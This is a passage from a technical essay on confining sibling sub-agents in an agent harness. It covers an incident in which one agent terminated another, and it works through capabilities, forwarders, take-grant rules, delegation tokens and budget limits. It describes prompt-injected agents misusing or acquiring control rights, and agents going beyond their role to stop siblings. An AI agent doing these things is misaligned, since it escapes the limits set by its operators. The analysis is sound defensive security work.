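| The follow-up message command | Open until 2026.3.22 | Tracker's model reads a message and stops working |
| The web address for ending sessions | Open until 2026.3.25 | The server ends the run, if Reporter has a valid login token |
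| The command line | Switched on for the tests | Reporter stops a program that Tracker's work depends on |

The command line seems most likely. It was the main change from the default settings, it needs no OpenClaw login, and a job that repeats every ten seconds could easily run as a script. Shell access would also help explain how Reporter found its sibling after the fix removed the usual list. But this is a guess, since Cai and colleagues don't report which commands or tool calls Reporter made, and confirming it would take a log of those calls.

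### Something must have ended the run

Cai and colleagues instead attribute the termination to Reporter's "reasoning layer rather than a discrete tool invocation", and conclude that a check on explicit kill commands would not be enough.

This can't be literally true. Tracker does not stop running just because another model decides that it should. Some operation must have carried out the decision, whether a tool call, a shell command, a web request or a message that Tracker's own model acted on. The remedy that Cai and colleagues propose also requires such an operation, because their registry would suspend it and ask the parent to approve the termination.

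Guarding a single command is not enough. A check inside a tool named `kill` doesn't block a request to a web address that ends the same session, and OpenClaw had to repair its routes one after another. It's better to put the check in the code that ends a run, so that every request has to pass it, however the request arrived. That code would need to receive the original caller's identity. If it received only "the server" or "the parent" as the caller, the mistake that caused the March flaw would recur.

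A shell can bypass the harness. If Reader and Builder run under the same user account on the same machine, Reader's shell can stop Builder's programs without going through OpenClaw, and the operating system will allow it because the same user owns both agents' processes. The operating system then has to enforce the restriction, for example through a separate container or user account for each sibling.

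A check on termination also can't help if Tracker stopped because Reporter asked it to. In that case no other program ended the run; Tracker's model treated a sibling's message as an order. A fix would have to apply to the delivery of the message or to Tracker's rules for handling it.

### Why the ownership check matters more now

Removing the `subagents` tool from leaf agents was a strong protection when every child was a leaf. That was the default in May 2026, when OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.5.7 listed a depth limit of one layer. By September the default was five layers, and only agents in the fifth were leaves. Most tasks split only once or twice, so they never create an agent that loses the tool.

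Siblings are always at the same depth, so a depth limit normally makes all of them leaves or none of them. Reader, Builder and Checker would all have lost the `subagents` tool under the old default, but they all keep it under the new one. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, children above the fifth layer get `subagents` along with the tools for spawning agents, listing sessions and reading their history.

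The `subagents` tool has become less powerful. In June, the documentation for version 2026.6.9 described it as a "visibility helper" for listing runs. By September it could list and cancel runs, but the documentation no longer mentioned steering. Ordinary children also lose `sessions_send`, which can steer another session, at every depth. They also lose `session_status`, which once let them change a sibling's model.

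Different protections now prevent ordinary siblings from steering and terminating each other. Reader can't steer Builder through OpenClaw's session tools because it lacks the tool to do so. Reader does have a tool that can cancel runs, but a check prevents it from cancelling Builder, which is outside Reader's own part of the tree. If that check failed again, as it did in March, the depth limit would no longer provide a second barrier.

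After the March repairs, the role recorded when a child was spawned determined whether it counted as a leaf. OpenClaw now keeps that record only as history and uses the current depth setting instead. If an operator raises the depth limit from one layer to five while Reader is running, Reader gains the tools for spawning and cancelling. The ownership check therefore can't rely on stored roles and has to work for agents that were leaves when their parent created them.

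A developer who doesn't need nested agents can set the limit back to one, which again removes the `subagents` tool from every ordinary child. But Builder can then no longer spawn a helper such as Linter.

The check on `subagents` doesn't by itself determine whether what OpenClaw calls visible sessions can control their siblings. These are lasting children that appear in the user's sidebar, where the user can give them further instructions. In October, the tool policy still withheld `sessions_send` from them. By late November, OpenClaw had lifted the built-in restrictions, and visible children could use the session tools like any other session. One of those tools can stop another session that the caller has authority over, and `sessions_send` can steer one.

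A separate visibility setting largely determines which sessions a visible child can reach. OpenClaw introduced it in February after the problem described in OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026), in which session tools could expose one user's transcripts to other users of a shared agent. The default was then "tree", which limits most sessions to themselves and the sessions they spawned. By September the default for agents outside a sandbox was "all", which covers every session on the server. One visible sibling can therefore steer another under the default settings, unless another access rule blocks it. Setting visibility back to "tree" prevents this because the caller did not spawn its sibling.

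## Capabilities: a sibling may act only on what it has been handed

OpenClaw's default visibility setting lets an agent outside a sandbox name any session on the server, so other checks have to refuse the requests that should fail. In a capability system, by contrast, a new agent starts with no access to any other agent and can act only on those it has been given a reference to. Knowing a sibling's name doesn't give it access, because the harness doesn't accept names.

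*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes the object-capability model, which is the standard version of capabilities, and traces it to the same 1960s MIT design that let programs create "inferior" environments. In this model, a reference carries messages to its target as well as naming it and granting permission to use it, and no program can separate the name from the permission.

### Four ways to get a reference

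Miller lists every way in which one thing can come to hold a reference to another:

| Way | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial conditions | The holder had the reference when the system started | The root agent starts with a reference to the user's chat |
| Parenthood | A creator receives the only reference to what it creates | Parent spawns Builder |
| Endowment | A creator gives its new creation references that it already holds | Parent spawns Checker with a reference to Builder |
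| Introduction | Someone who holds references to two things sends one of them to the other | Parent sends Reader a reference to Builder |

The sibling rule follows from this list. Just after the spawn, only Parent holds a reference to Builder. Another agent can get one only through endowment or introduction, and both require an agent that already holds one. Reader can therefore get a reference only through a chain of handovers that began with Parent. Until then, Reader can't steer or terminate Builder, or see that it exists. All six cells between the siblings start empty, although nobody has written a rule about siblings.

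If the harness gives Builder a reference to Builder itself, Builder can pass that on too, so *H* starts with two members. A harness can avoid this by giving agents no reference to themselves, or only one that accepts plain messages.

The order of spawning also matters. If Parent spawns Builder first, it can endow Checker with a reference to Builder, but Builder can get a reference to Checker only through a later introduction, because Checker doesn't exist when Builder is spawned.

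To make an introduction, an agent must hold a reference to the receiver as well as to the thing handed over. This requirement deals with the problem Lampson illustrated with cheating on a test, where Builder gives Reader its right to the shell. Builder can do so only if it holds a reference to Reader. Miller points out that Lampson's account of capabilities lacks this requirement, which would explain why Lampson needed the separate "augment" right.

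All of this assumes that a child starts with only what its parent passes to it. Miller calls this condition loader isolation. The usual way to break it is a "magic name", a word that the system connects to a power the parent never passed on. Java does not meet the condition because programs can always reach certain powerful system classes by name.

Agent harnesses have plenty of magic names. OpenClaw's shared credential pool is one, because no parent can withhold it. A shell adds many more, because the operating system accepts file paths and process numbers from any process running under the right user account. Adding references to such a harness would achieve little if these names still worked. Hardy warned that systems combining capabilities with traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

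### A pause button with an off switch

Suppose Parent wants to let Checker pause Builder (the "interrupt" operation in the earlier table) if Builder starts deleting test data. The mechanism is simple, though whether a checking agent should have that right is a separate question.

Parent can't just pass on its own reference, because that would let Checker steer and terminate Builder too. It instead has the harness create a forwarder, a small program that stands between Checker and Builder. Redell described a version with an off switch in 1974, which Miller calls the caretaker. The sketch below adds a list of permitted operations:

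```
make_forwarder(target, permitted):
    enabled = true

    forward(operation):
        if not enabled: refuse
        if operation not in permitted: refuse
        send operation to target

    switch_off():
        enabled = false

    return forward, switch_off
```

Parent calls this with Builder as the target and "pause" as the only permitted operation. It gives `forward` to Checker and keeps `switch_off`.

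| Event | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Checker asks to pause Builder | Builder's turn stops, and it keeps its context |
| Checker asks to steer Builder | The forwarder refuses |
| Checker asks to terminate Builder | The forwarder refuses |
| Parent uses the switch | Nothing visible happens to Builder or Checker |
| Checker asks to pause Builder again | The forwarder refuses |

The forwarder is ordinary code, so instructions on a hostile web page can't manipulate it. Checker also can't bypass it, because the forwarder never gives Checker its reference to Builder.

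However, Builder might include a direct reference to itself in its reply to the pause, and Checker could then ignore the forwarder from that point on. Miller's remedy is a membrane, which puts a new forwarder around every reference that crosses in either direction and connects them all to the same switch. Pausing needs no reply beyond "done", so the simple forwarder is enough here. A membrane lets plain data through unwrapped, because nobody can take back what the receiver has already learned. This is a bigger limitation for language-model agents than for most programs, since nearly everything they exchange is text.

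When Parent uses the switch, Checker's list of references stays the same. It still holds the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer does anything. A system can therefore keep each agent's list fixed, as Cai and colleagues wanted, and still revoke rights, which their registry cannot do.

Forwarders make auditing harder. If a developer asks the harness which agents hold a reference to Builder, it will list only Parent, even though Checker can pause Builder through a forwarder. Miller distinguishes *permission*, which is direct access, from *authority*, which includes every effect a program can cause through others. Checker has authority to pause Builder without direct access to it. The same gap appeared with Parent's hook under the descent rule. An audit of control between siblings therefore has to trace the forwarders and check what each one allows.

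### The same tree with an access list

An access list stores the rights with the target. Builder's list would contain "Parent: everything" and "Checker: pause", and the harness would look up the caller's name whenever a request arrived. In the access matrix, this list is a column, while the references an agent holds form a row. At any moment, access lists and capabilities can permit the same operations.

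Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that access lists and capabilities are no longer alike once the system changes. With access lists, if Parent spawns a fourth child, someone has to edit the list of every sibling that the new child may act on. If Parent instead gives the new child references to those siblings when spawning it, the siblings' records stay the same. Miller and colleagues also object that real access lists don't distinguish between the programs that one user runs. This objection is weaker for agents, because a harness can identify each agent separately, as OpenClaw's ownership check does.

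The more important difference is that an access list separates the name of a target from the permission to act on it, which makes a confused deputy possible. Suppose Reader has a child called Fetcher, and Checker tests files for its siblings. A sibling can also ask Checker to pause a given agent during the test so that the files don't change. Checker is on the access lists of both Fetcher and Builder, with the right to pause them.

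A web page then injects Reader, which requests a test and gives "Builder" as the agent to pause. Under the access list, the attack works as follows:

1. Checker passes the name "Builder" to the harness and asks for a pause.
2. The harness finds Checker on Builder's list and permits it.
3. Builder stops, although Reader had no right to pause it.

When agents use references, a request to Checker must include a reference to the agent that Checker should pause. Reader holds a reference to Fetcher but not to Builder, so it can't ask Checker to pause Builder. Checker has its own reference to Builder for emergencies, but doesn't use it to carry out other agents' requests.

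Hardy's company added a system call after the compiler overwrote its billing records. The call let a program choose which of its two sources of authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two, and there was no obvious way to extend it. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one reference to its statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output, so it would have no file names to confuse.

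The protection depends on Checker using the reference that came with the request. Miller and colleagues compare the alternative to someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens. A language model could easily do this. If Reader writes "please pause Builder" in an ordinary message, Checker's model may use its own reference to Builder. It is safer to run the service as a fixed program that can use only the reference in the request.

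Capabilities also can't stop an agent from misusing its own rights when a message persuades it to. In the original attack, Reader talked Builder into running a command in Builder's own shell. A capability system prevents this only if Reader has no reference for sending Builder text.

### Can a right over Builder reach Reader?

If agents can hand references on, a parent needs to know where a right could end up before granting it. The take-grant model, for which Lipton and Snyder (1977) published *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, answers this with a diagram. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from *x* to *y* shows the rights that *x* holds over *y*. Two of the rights, "take" and "grant", move other rights around. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules:

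- **Take:** if *x* has "take" over *y*, then *x* can copy any right that *y* holds over *z*.
- **Grant:** if *x* has "grant" over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* holds over *z*.
- **Create:** *x* can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can give up rights that it holds over *y*.

Suppose Parent can steer Builder and has "grant" over Checker, and Checker has "grant" over Reader. Two steps are enough:

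1. Parent grants Checker the right to steer Builder.
2. Checker grants Reader the right to steer Builder.

Parent took only the first of these decisions. The second was up to Checker.

A more surprising result is that rights can also travel backwards along a "grant" arrow. Suppose that Checker can steer Builder and has no rights over Reader, while Reader has "grant" over Checker. It looks as though Reader can only give rights to Checker and never receive any. But Snyder's model allows this:

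1. Reader creates an empty container, Box, with "take" and "grant" over it.
2. Reader grants Checker the right "grant" over Box.
3. Checker grants Box the right to steer Builder.
4. Reader takes the right to steer Builder from Box.

Checker has to cooperate in the third step, so an injected Reader would need to fool it. Snyder calls the number of agents that must act the size of the "conspiracy", which is two here. The size would be one if Reader had "take" over Builder itself, because Reader could then copy Builder's right to the shell while Builder did nothing. A parent should therefore be much more reluctant to allow "take" than "grant" between siblings.

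Because of such detours, the direction of an arrow between two active agents does not matter. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) defines an island as a largest possible group of active agents connected by "take" or "grant" arrows. Any agent on an island can obtain any right that another agent there holds. Passive things such as Box can also form bridges between islands. A program can check, in time proportional to the size of the diagram, whether a given right can reach a given agent, even if agents can create others without limit.

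The test is unhelpful when applied directly to the three siblings. Parent can grant rights to all its children, so all four agents form one island and Reader could obtain control over Builder, but this only means that Parent could hand it over. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, recommend deleting any "reliable" subjects, those trusted not to pass the right on, before running the test. Without Parent, and without shared containers, Reader, Builder and Checker are three islands of one agent each. A "grant" arrow between Reader and Checker, in either direction, joins those two. Reader can then obtain whatever rights Checker holds over Builder. If Parent used a forwarder, the only such right is "pause".

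In the pure object-capability model, a message sent along any reference can contain other references, so every reference works like a "grant" arrow. The test would therefore assume that the forwarder might give Checker its full reference to Builder, which the code never does. Miller objects that this kind of analysis rejects safe arrangements because it treats every program as hostile. To avoid this, the developer can read the forwarder's dozen lines and mark it as reliable, or have the harness refuse to carry references inside a pause request.

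Harrison and colleagues asked the same question about a much wider range of systems. In their model, a designer can write any set of commands of the form "if these rights are in these cells, make these changes to the matrix". They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a right can leak to a cell that didn't have it before.

The proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape. Each subject in a row represents one cell of the tape and owns the next subject. The rights a subject has over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. Each command carries out one move. A particular right appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will.

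Harrison and colleagues pointed out that one can still prove a particular system safe, though Miller says people often take their result to mean that nobody can ever decide whether a system is safe. Take-grant shows that a fixed set of rules can make the question easy. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. Spawning falls outside that class because it adds an agent and also gives the parent rights over it. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, neither of them in the main proof. One was in a proof about these single-change systems, which they corrected, and the other was in a method for converting one version of the safety question into another.

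A harness should have few rules for passing on rights and keep them fixed. If every developer can write new conditional grants, there may be no general way to tell whether Reader can end up steering Builder. Limiting the number of agents makes the question decidable, but Harrison and colleagues proved that it can still be extremely hard to answer.

### Spread, revocation and leaked secrets

Critics of capabilities have long argued that references spread out of control. In an attack that Boebert published in 1984, discussed by Miller and colleagues, one program writes its capability into shared memory, and a second program, which should never have had it, reads it there. Checker could pass a capability to Reader the same way through a shared notes file. The attack works only if a capability is a piece of data that any program can copy. Most capability systems keep references apart from data,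 so writing one into a file does not pass on the access.

This limits how references spread, but Parent isn't automatically notified when they do. If Parent lets Checker hand references to Reader, later handovers don't go through Parent. The harness carries out each handover, so it can log it or notify Parent.

Nobody can remove a reference from its holder, as critics say. Parent can still revoke access, but only if it set up a forwarder that it can switch off before handing anything over. Switching off the forwarder also cuts off everyone who received it later. If Checker passed its pause button to Reader, both lose it, which is what Parent would want if it distrusts Checker. To cut off one and keep the other, Parent needs a separate forwarder for each. Chains of forwarders used to raise worries about speed, but the delay hardly matters compared with the time a model takes to write a reply.

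A newer problem is that a language model might leak a capability. Some systems represent a capability as a long random number, and anyone who knows the number can use the capability. Miller calls this a Swiss number, after the popular idea of Swiss bank accounts, and uses it for references between machines. If a harness put such a number into Checker's context, a hostile message might get Checker's model to repeat it, and whoever read the reply could pause Builder.

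The solution is to keep the reference in the harness and show the model only a local handle. The harness has a separate table for each agent:

| Handle | In Checker's table | In Reader's table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Report to Parent | Report to Parent |
| 2 | Pause Builder | Fetch a web page |

If Reader learns that Checker uses handle 2 to pause Builder and tries handle 2 itself, Reader fetches a web page instead, because each agent's handles refer to entries in its own table. Unix file descriptors work in much the same way. To share a reference, Checker would call a handover tool with its handle for Reader and the handle it wants to pass on. The harness would add an entry to Reader's table. If Checker has no handle for Reader, it can't make the call.

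*CapSeal* (2026) applies the same idea to passwords and keys. The agent never receives the secret in plain text, and a separate program uses it on the agent's behalf. Some existing secret stores also let programs use a key without exporting it, but *CapSeal* does not share their assumption that the requesting program is trustworthy, because a prompt may be steering the agent.

Handles prevent leaks but not misuse. A prompt-injected Checker can still pause Builder every few seconds for no reason, and Parent then has to notice and use the switch.

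### Does a ban on passing rights backfire?

Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, draws on years of consulting to argue against restrictions on delegation, including "do not delegate" flags, limits on how many times a right can be passed on, and restrictions on who may receive it. The argument would also apply to a rule that siblings may never pass references on.

In Karp's example, someone has permission to query and update a database but has reached the limit on delegating that permission. They want to run a program that they only half trust and that only needs to query. The limit stops them from giving the program query-only access, so they may be tempted to give it their own credential, which also allows updates. If they do, the limit has made the system less secure, and the logs no longer show who did what. Even if the system prevents people from sharing credentials,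 they can still make requests on each other's behalf. Karp would rather have a policy that asks people not to delegate, lets them give a reason for an exception, and records it.

Karp's argument is about people, and only part of it applies to siblings. Checker can't share a credential if it holds only a handle, because the handle works only in Checker's own table. That removes the workaround that worries Karp most. But Checker can still act on Reader's behalf. If Reader asks by message for a pause and Checker agrees, the harness records a pause by Checker, and the log doesn't show that Reader asked for it. No ban on handovers can prevent this while the two can exchange messages.

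The database example applies well to an agent's own children. Suppose Builder wants to give Linter permission to read the code but not change it. If a limit on delegation prevents this, Builder has to check the code itself with its full rights. Builder should always be able to pass a narrower right to its children.

Between siblings, I think a firm ban is usually better than Karp's polite request. Karp says most people want to obey a policy unless it stops them doing their job, but an injected Reader may follow an attacker's instructions instead. Parent can still allow the legitimate exceptions that concern Karp. If Checker thinks Reader needs the pause button, it can ask Parent to make the introduction and give its reason, which the harness records. Checker then has to wait for Parent.

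### Capabilities in language-model agents

The best-known system for language models with "capabilities" in its name uses the word differently. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, attaches labels to data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as web pages and extracts values from it.
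3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the values and their labels, and permits or refuses the call.

Under CaMeL, a prompt injection in a web page can change a value but can't add a step to the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on securing multi-agent systems, reports that CaMeL is much more secure than methods such as filtering the available tools, but somewhat less useful.

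CaMeL's labels would help when a web page's instruction reaches Builder through Parent, but they don't determine which sibling may steer which. If Parent worked like CaMeL's planner, it would decide what to ask Reader and what to send to Builder before any agent read the page. A policy could then keep any value from the web out of shell commands. But the page could still make Reader return a false value, and Parent couldn't change its plan based on what Reader found.

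Two systems from late 2026 are closer to capabilities in the older sense. *AGENTCAP* (2026) puts a gate between the agents and their tools, which checks every proposed call outside the model. Rights can pass only from parent to child, as signed records. Each handover keeps the same action and target, can't extend the time limit or budget, and must reduce the number of further handovers allowed. In the scenarios tested, the gate blocked every unauthorised call and allowed every legitimate one.

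Under these rules, Checker can't pass its pause button to Reader, which would have to get one from Parent. But Karp's objection applies to the shrinking number of allowed handovers. Once that number reaches zero, Builder can't give Linter even a narrower right.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) ties each capability to a holder and purpose, and records the chain of delegation so that a revocation can be applied along it. This differs from the object-capability model, in which possessing a capability is enough to use it. If a capability naming Checker as its holder leaked to Reader, Reader couldn't use it. The extra check also catches an agent that tries to give its child broader rights than its own, or to use a right after an agent upstream has lost it.

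Most developers would have to add their own means of confining agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which assumed that the model could not be trusted, found that three of four popular frameworks provided none and the fourth provided only partial protection.

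## Delegation credentials: how a parent passes on part of its rights

A harness can enforce handles because it carries out every call between its own agents, but a service on another company's computers can't look in the harness's tables. If Reader asks the company that hosts the project's code for a list of open bugs, the host has to work out from the web request alone what the sender may do, and on whose behalf. Reader therefore includes a credential, a piece of data that the host can check.

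A delegation credential carries only part of the parent's rights, and some kinds also record who is using it. If Parent instead gave every child a copy of its own credential, the host couldn't tell the siblings apart, each could do whatever Parent can, and Parent couldn't cut off one without cutting off the rest.

### Token exchange

OAuth is the usual way for a person to let a program use an account without giving it the password. An authorisation server issues the program an access token, which the service that holds the account accepts in place of the password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can exchange one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 8693, a Proposed Standard.

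Suppose a user called Alice has let Parent read and change the project at the code host, and Parent wants Reader to read bug reports and do nothing else:

1. The harness sends the authorisation server Parent's token, which shows whose authority Reader would use, and a second token that identifies Reader. It asks for permission to read bug reports at the code host.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides, under its own policy, whether Reader may act for Alice.
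3. The server signs a new token for Reader.
4. Reader sends this token to the code host, which checks the signature, the expiry time, whether the token is meant for this host, and whether it covers the request.

In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
sub:    alice
aud:    code-host
scope:  read-bugs
exp:    12:05
act:    reader
        act: parent
```

The `sub` field names the person whose authority Reader is using. The outer `act` field names the current actor, and the inner one names the previous actor. Reader can't change these fields without invalidating the server's signature.

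A further field, `client_id`, identifies the registered software. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules for keeping these identities distinct. The rules matter for siblings because Reader, Builder and Checker may all run in one harness with one registration, so a host that looks only at `client_id` would treat them as the same agent.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower than the old one, so the server's policy has to ensure it. The inner `act` entries are for information only, and a host that follows the standard decides based on the subject and the current actor. If Reader obtained a token for Builder, the record would show Builder, then Reader, then Parent, but the host couldn't use Reader's involvement as a reason to refuse the request. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad,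 Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add that servers have no common rules for extending or validating such a chain, and propose six.

### Macaroons

Under token exchange, the harness has to contact the authorisation server for every new child. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduces a credential that its holder can narrow by adding restrictions, called caveats, without contacting anyone.

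A macaroon depends on a keyed hash, written HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The code host has a secret key *K* and issues Parent a macaroon with the identifier "731":

1. The host computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "731") and gives Parent the identifier and *s*₀.
2. Parent adds a caveat by computing *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read only").
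3. Parent adds another by computing *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "bug reports only").
4. Parent gives Reader the identifier, the two caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁.
5. When Reader makes a request, the host starts from *K*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with *s*₂. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

Reader can add a third caveat, since that needs only *s*₂. To remove "bug reports only", Reader would need *s*₁, which it can't recover from *s*₂. Each caveat can therefore only shrink the set of requests that the host accepts:

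Allowed(*m* + *c*) = Allowed(*m*) ∩ Allowed(*c*) ⊆ Allowed(*m*)

Expiry works the same way. Madden (2024) describes using macaroons with OAuth, where a token expires at its original expiry time or at the earliest one a holder has added, whichever comes first.

A macaroon shows which restrictions apply, but not who added them unless a caveat includes that information. It is also a bearer token, as Hacking Distributed (2014) explains, so anyone with a copy can use it. If Reader sends its macaroon to Builder, the host can't tell which of them is using it. Parent's own copy has no caveats, so Parent has to keep it away from the children. Madden gives the lack of a formal standard as one reason not to use macaroons.

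### Four conditions, and a budget that three children overspend

For a parent *p* with children *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, a safe delegation system should enforce four conditions:

- **Permissions:** *P*(*c*ᵢ) ⊆ *P*(*p*)
- **Scope**, the resources to which the permissions apply: *S*(*c*ᵢ) ⊆ *S*(*p*)
- **Budget:** *B*(*c*₁) + … + *B*(*c*ₙ) ≤ *B*(*p*), where *B*(*p*) is what the parent has not yet spent
- **Expiry:** *E*(*c*ᵢ) ≤ *E*(*p*)

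Checking permissions and scope separately can give a child rights that its parent lacks. Suppose Parent may read file 1 and change file 2. "Change" is then among its permissions and file 1 is within its scope, so a child that asks to change file 1 passes both tests. The check should instead compare pairs of an operation and a resource.

The budget condition differs from the others because it applies to all the children together. Suppose Parent has 100 units, such as paid searches, and requests 60 for each of its three children, or 180 in total.

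| Request | Compared with the original 100 | Compared with what is left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 for Reader | permit | permit, leaving 40 |
| 60 for Builder | permit | refuse |
| 60 for Checker | permit | refuse |
| **Total granted** | **180** | **60** |

Each grant is within the parent's budget, but together they exceed it by 80. The issuer therefore needs one shared account for all the siblings, and it has to check the balance and subtract the grant in a single uninterruptible step, called an atomic operation. Otherwise the issuer could process two requests for 60 at the same time, read a balance of 100 for both, and write back 40 each time. The account would then show 40 units left, although the issuer had granted 120.

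Song, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the sum rule directly in *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration*. Their authorisation server issues one token for the whole group of child agents and another for each member, and the members' limits can't total more than the group's. In their example, the group may make 100 calls and one member may make 20.

Fixed shares can leave Builder with no calls while Checker has 25 it doesn't need. Parent could instead cap each child at 60 calls and count every call against a shared limit of 100. That wastes fewer calls, but a prompt-injected Reader could use up its 60 and leave only 40 for both siblings, which could stop their work even though Reader holds no control right over them. I think fixed shares are safer when one sibling reads text from strangers.

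A child that uses several services may also be able to exceed its call limit. Song and colleagues have the service check that a member hasn't used up its calls. If two services keep separate counts, a child allowed 20 calls in total can make 20 to each, or 40 altogether.

In L3M, parents lend budget to their children, and no loan can exceed what the parent has left. When a child retires, only its unspent budget should return to the parent, or the parent could lend units that have already been spent. Eisenach and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that a subtree can't outspend its root, but it covers only one batch of loans, and they note that later loans and returns need a further proof.

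### When Reader gives Builder a right

The four conditions compare children with their parent, so they don't stop one child from passing a right to another. Suppose Reader has a token for a web gateway, a service that fetches pages and submits forms. Builder can read the company's private source code but has no gateway token and no other way to reach the internet. Parent has both rights and deliberately gave them to different children.

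If Reader sends Builder its token, Builder can post the source code on a stranger's website. Yet Builder still has nothing that Parent lacks:

*P*(Reader) ⊆ *P*(Parent) and *P*(Builder) ⊆ *P*(Parent), so *P*(Reader) ∪ *P*(Builder) ⊆ *P*(Parent)

No test of this form can detect the problem, because the union of two permitted sets is always a permitted set. The parent needs a separate list of pairs that no child may combine. For each pair {*x*, *y*} on the list and each child *c*, *P*(*c*) must not contain both *x* and *y*. To apply the list, the issuer has to know everything each child holds, including anything a sibling gave it, which is impossible if the children have bearer tokens.

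Preventing the handover also doesn't keep the source code private if the siblings can talk. Builder can put the code in a message, and Reader can post it with its own token. Eisenach and colleagues calculate how much could leak between two peers that communicate only by mail. One has private files and no network, and the other has a network and no private files. If the private agent's mail is always padded to a total of *k* bytes, then:

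*I*(source; sent | public) ≤ *I*(source; mail | public) ≤ *H*(mail | public) ≤ 8*k* bits

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, and *H* is the most information the mail could carry, given what is already public. The first inequality holds because the networked agent learns about the source only through the mail, so what it sends out can't reveal more about the source than the mail did. The last inequality holds because a byte has eight bits.

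If the mail is limited to 500 bytes, at most 4,000 bits can leak, however much the networked agent uploads. That protects most of a large codebase, but a password easily fits in 500 bytes. The bound assumes that the peers have no other channel, such as shared files or the timing of letters. L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the mail.

Siblings can often exchange results without exchanging rights. In one L3M pattern, the first agent may write and compile a program but not run it, and the second may run it but not change it. The parent gives the second agent the program's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. Such patterns are optional, and L3M also allows a human to give one agent both the private source and access to any website.

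### Keeping a right with the child that received it

A token can be restricted to one holder. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of Reader's public key in the token's `cnf` field, and Reader signs each request with the matching private key. If Builder copies the token, the service rejects its requests because Builder can't produce the signature. McGuinness uses the same field in several kinds of OAuth token, and Madden lists it among the restrictions a macaroon can carry.

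This separates siblings only if each has its own key. If the harness signs for all of them with one key, Builder can use Reader's token just as before. The harness should also withhold the keys from the models, as it does with references. Even with separate, protected keys, Reader can make a request for Builder and pass back the answer.

Parent can also forbid onward delegation. With token exchange, the authorisation server can refuse when Reader asks for a token on Builder's behalf. A macaroon's holder can pass it on without asking anyone, so the ban works only if a caveat ties the macaroon to a key.

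A complete ban on delegation would also stop Builder from giving its child Linter permission to read the code, and Karp's objection to such bans is strongest in this case. If the harness gives the server a trustworthy record of which agent created which, the server can issue Linter a narrower token and still refuse to issue one that passes Reader's rights to Builder.

A depth limit adds a fifth condition, *D*(*c*) ≤ *D*(*p*) − 1, where *D* is the number of layers that an agent may still create below itself. This limits how far rights can be passed down the tree. It doesn't stop siblings from passing tokens to each other, because they are at the same depth and handing over a token doesn't create an agent. A limit on the number of handovers, like the one in *AGENTCAP*, does apply to transfers between siblings.

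The owner of a resource may also want to limit the rights a parent passes on. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, consider companies that share trade documents under negotiated contracts. The holder of a macaroon alone decides how much to pass on, but in Lee and Lee's design the data's owner also sets an upper limit on any child agent's rights.

One example is a certificate of origin, a customs document. The main agent may read its public facts and commercial quantities. The agent's children may read only the public facts, and only for customs clearance, and they cannot pass this right on to their own children. A child can therefore check product codes, but is refused if it tries to look up the buyer's name.

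If *C* is the ceiling, every child must satisfy *P*(*c*) ⊆ *P*(*p*) ∩ *C*. Siblings that pool their rights still can't exceed *C*, so none of them can get a right that the owner leaves out. But the ceiling can't stop siblings from combining two rights that are both inside it. It also limits only what a child can request. Lee and Lee acknowledge that a parent with access to the buyer's name can look it up and paste it into the child's prompt. They have designed this part of their system but not evaluated it.

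### What the 2026 proposals allow between siblings

Two of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless someone renews them. Both are individual drafts, which means no IETF working group has adopted them.

Song and colleagues at Huawei wrote the first scheme, and Song prepared slides on it for the IETF's OAuth session in March 2026. A lead agent requests tokens for its whole group at once, so the children don't each have to contact the server. In the basic version, one token lists every child with the services it may use, and the lead agent may send the same token to all the children. A service "may verify" that the token lists it in the same entry as the child making the request.

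That check should be compulsory. If a service named only in Builder's entry skips it, Reader can use the shared token there. The lead agent can avoid this by sending each child only its own entry. The draft also has an optional group mode that gives every child a separate token.

The second draft has much more to say about siblings. Sato (2026), in *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems*, has a trusted component issue a signed record for each new agent. The record includes a spawn depth that falls by at least one with each generation, and an agent with a depth of 0 can't spawn. By default, siblings may not:

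- send each other messages or coordination signals
- read or change state that belongs to a sibling's task
- transfer budget directly to each other

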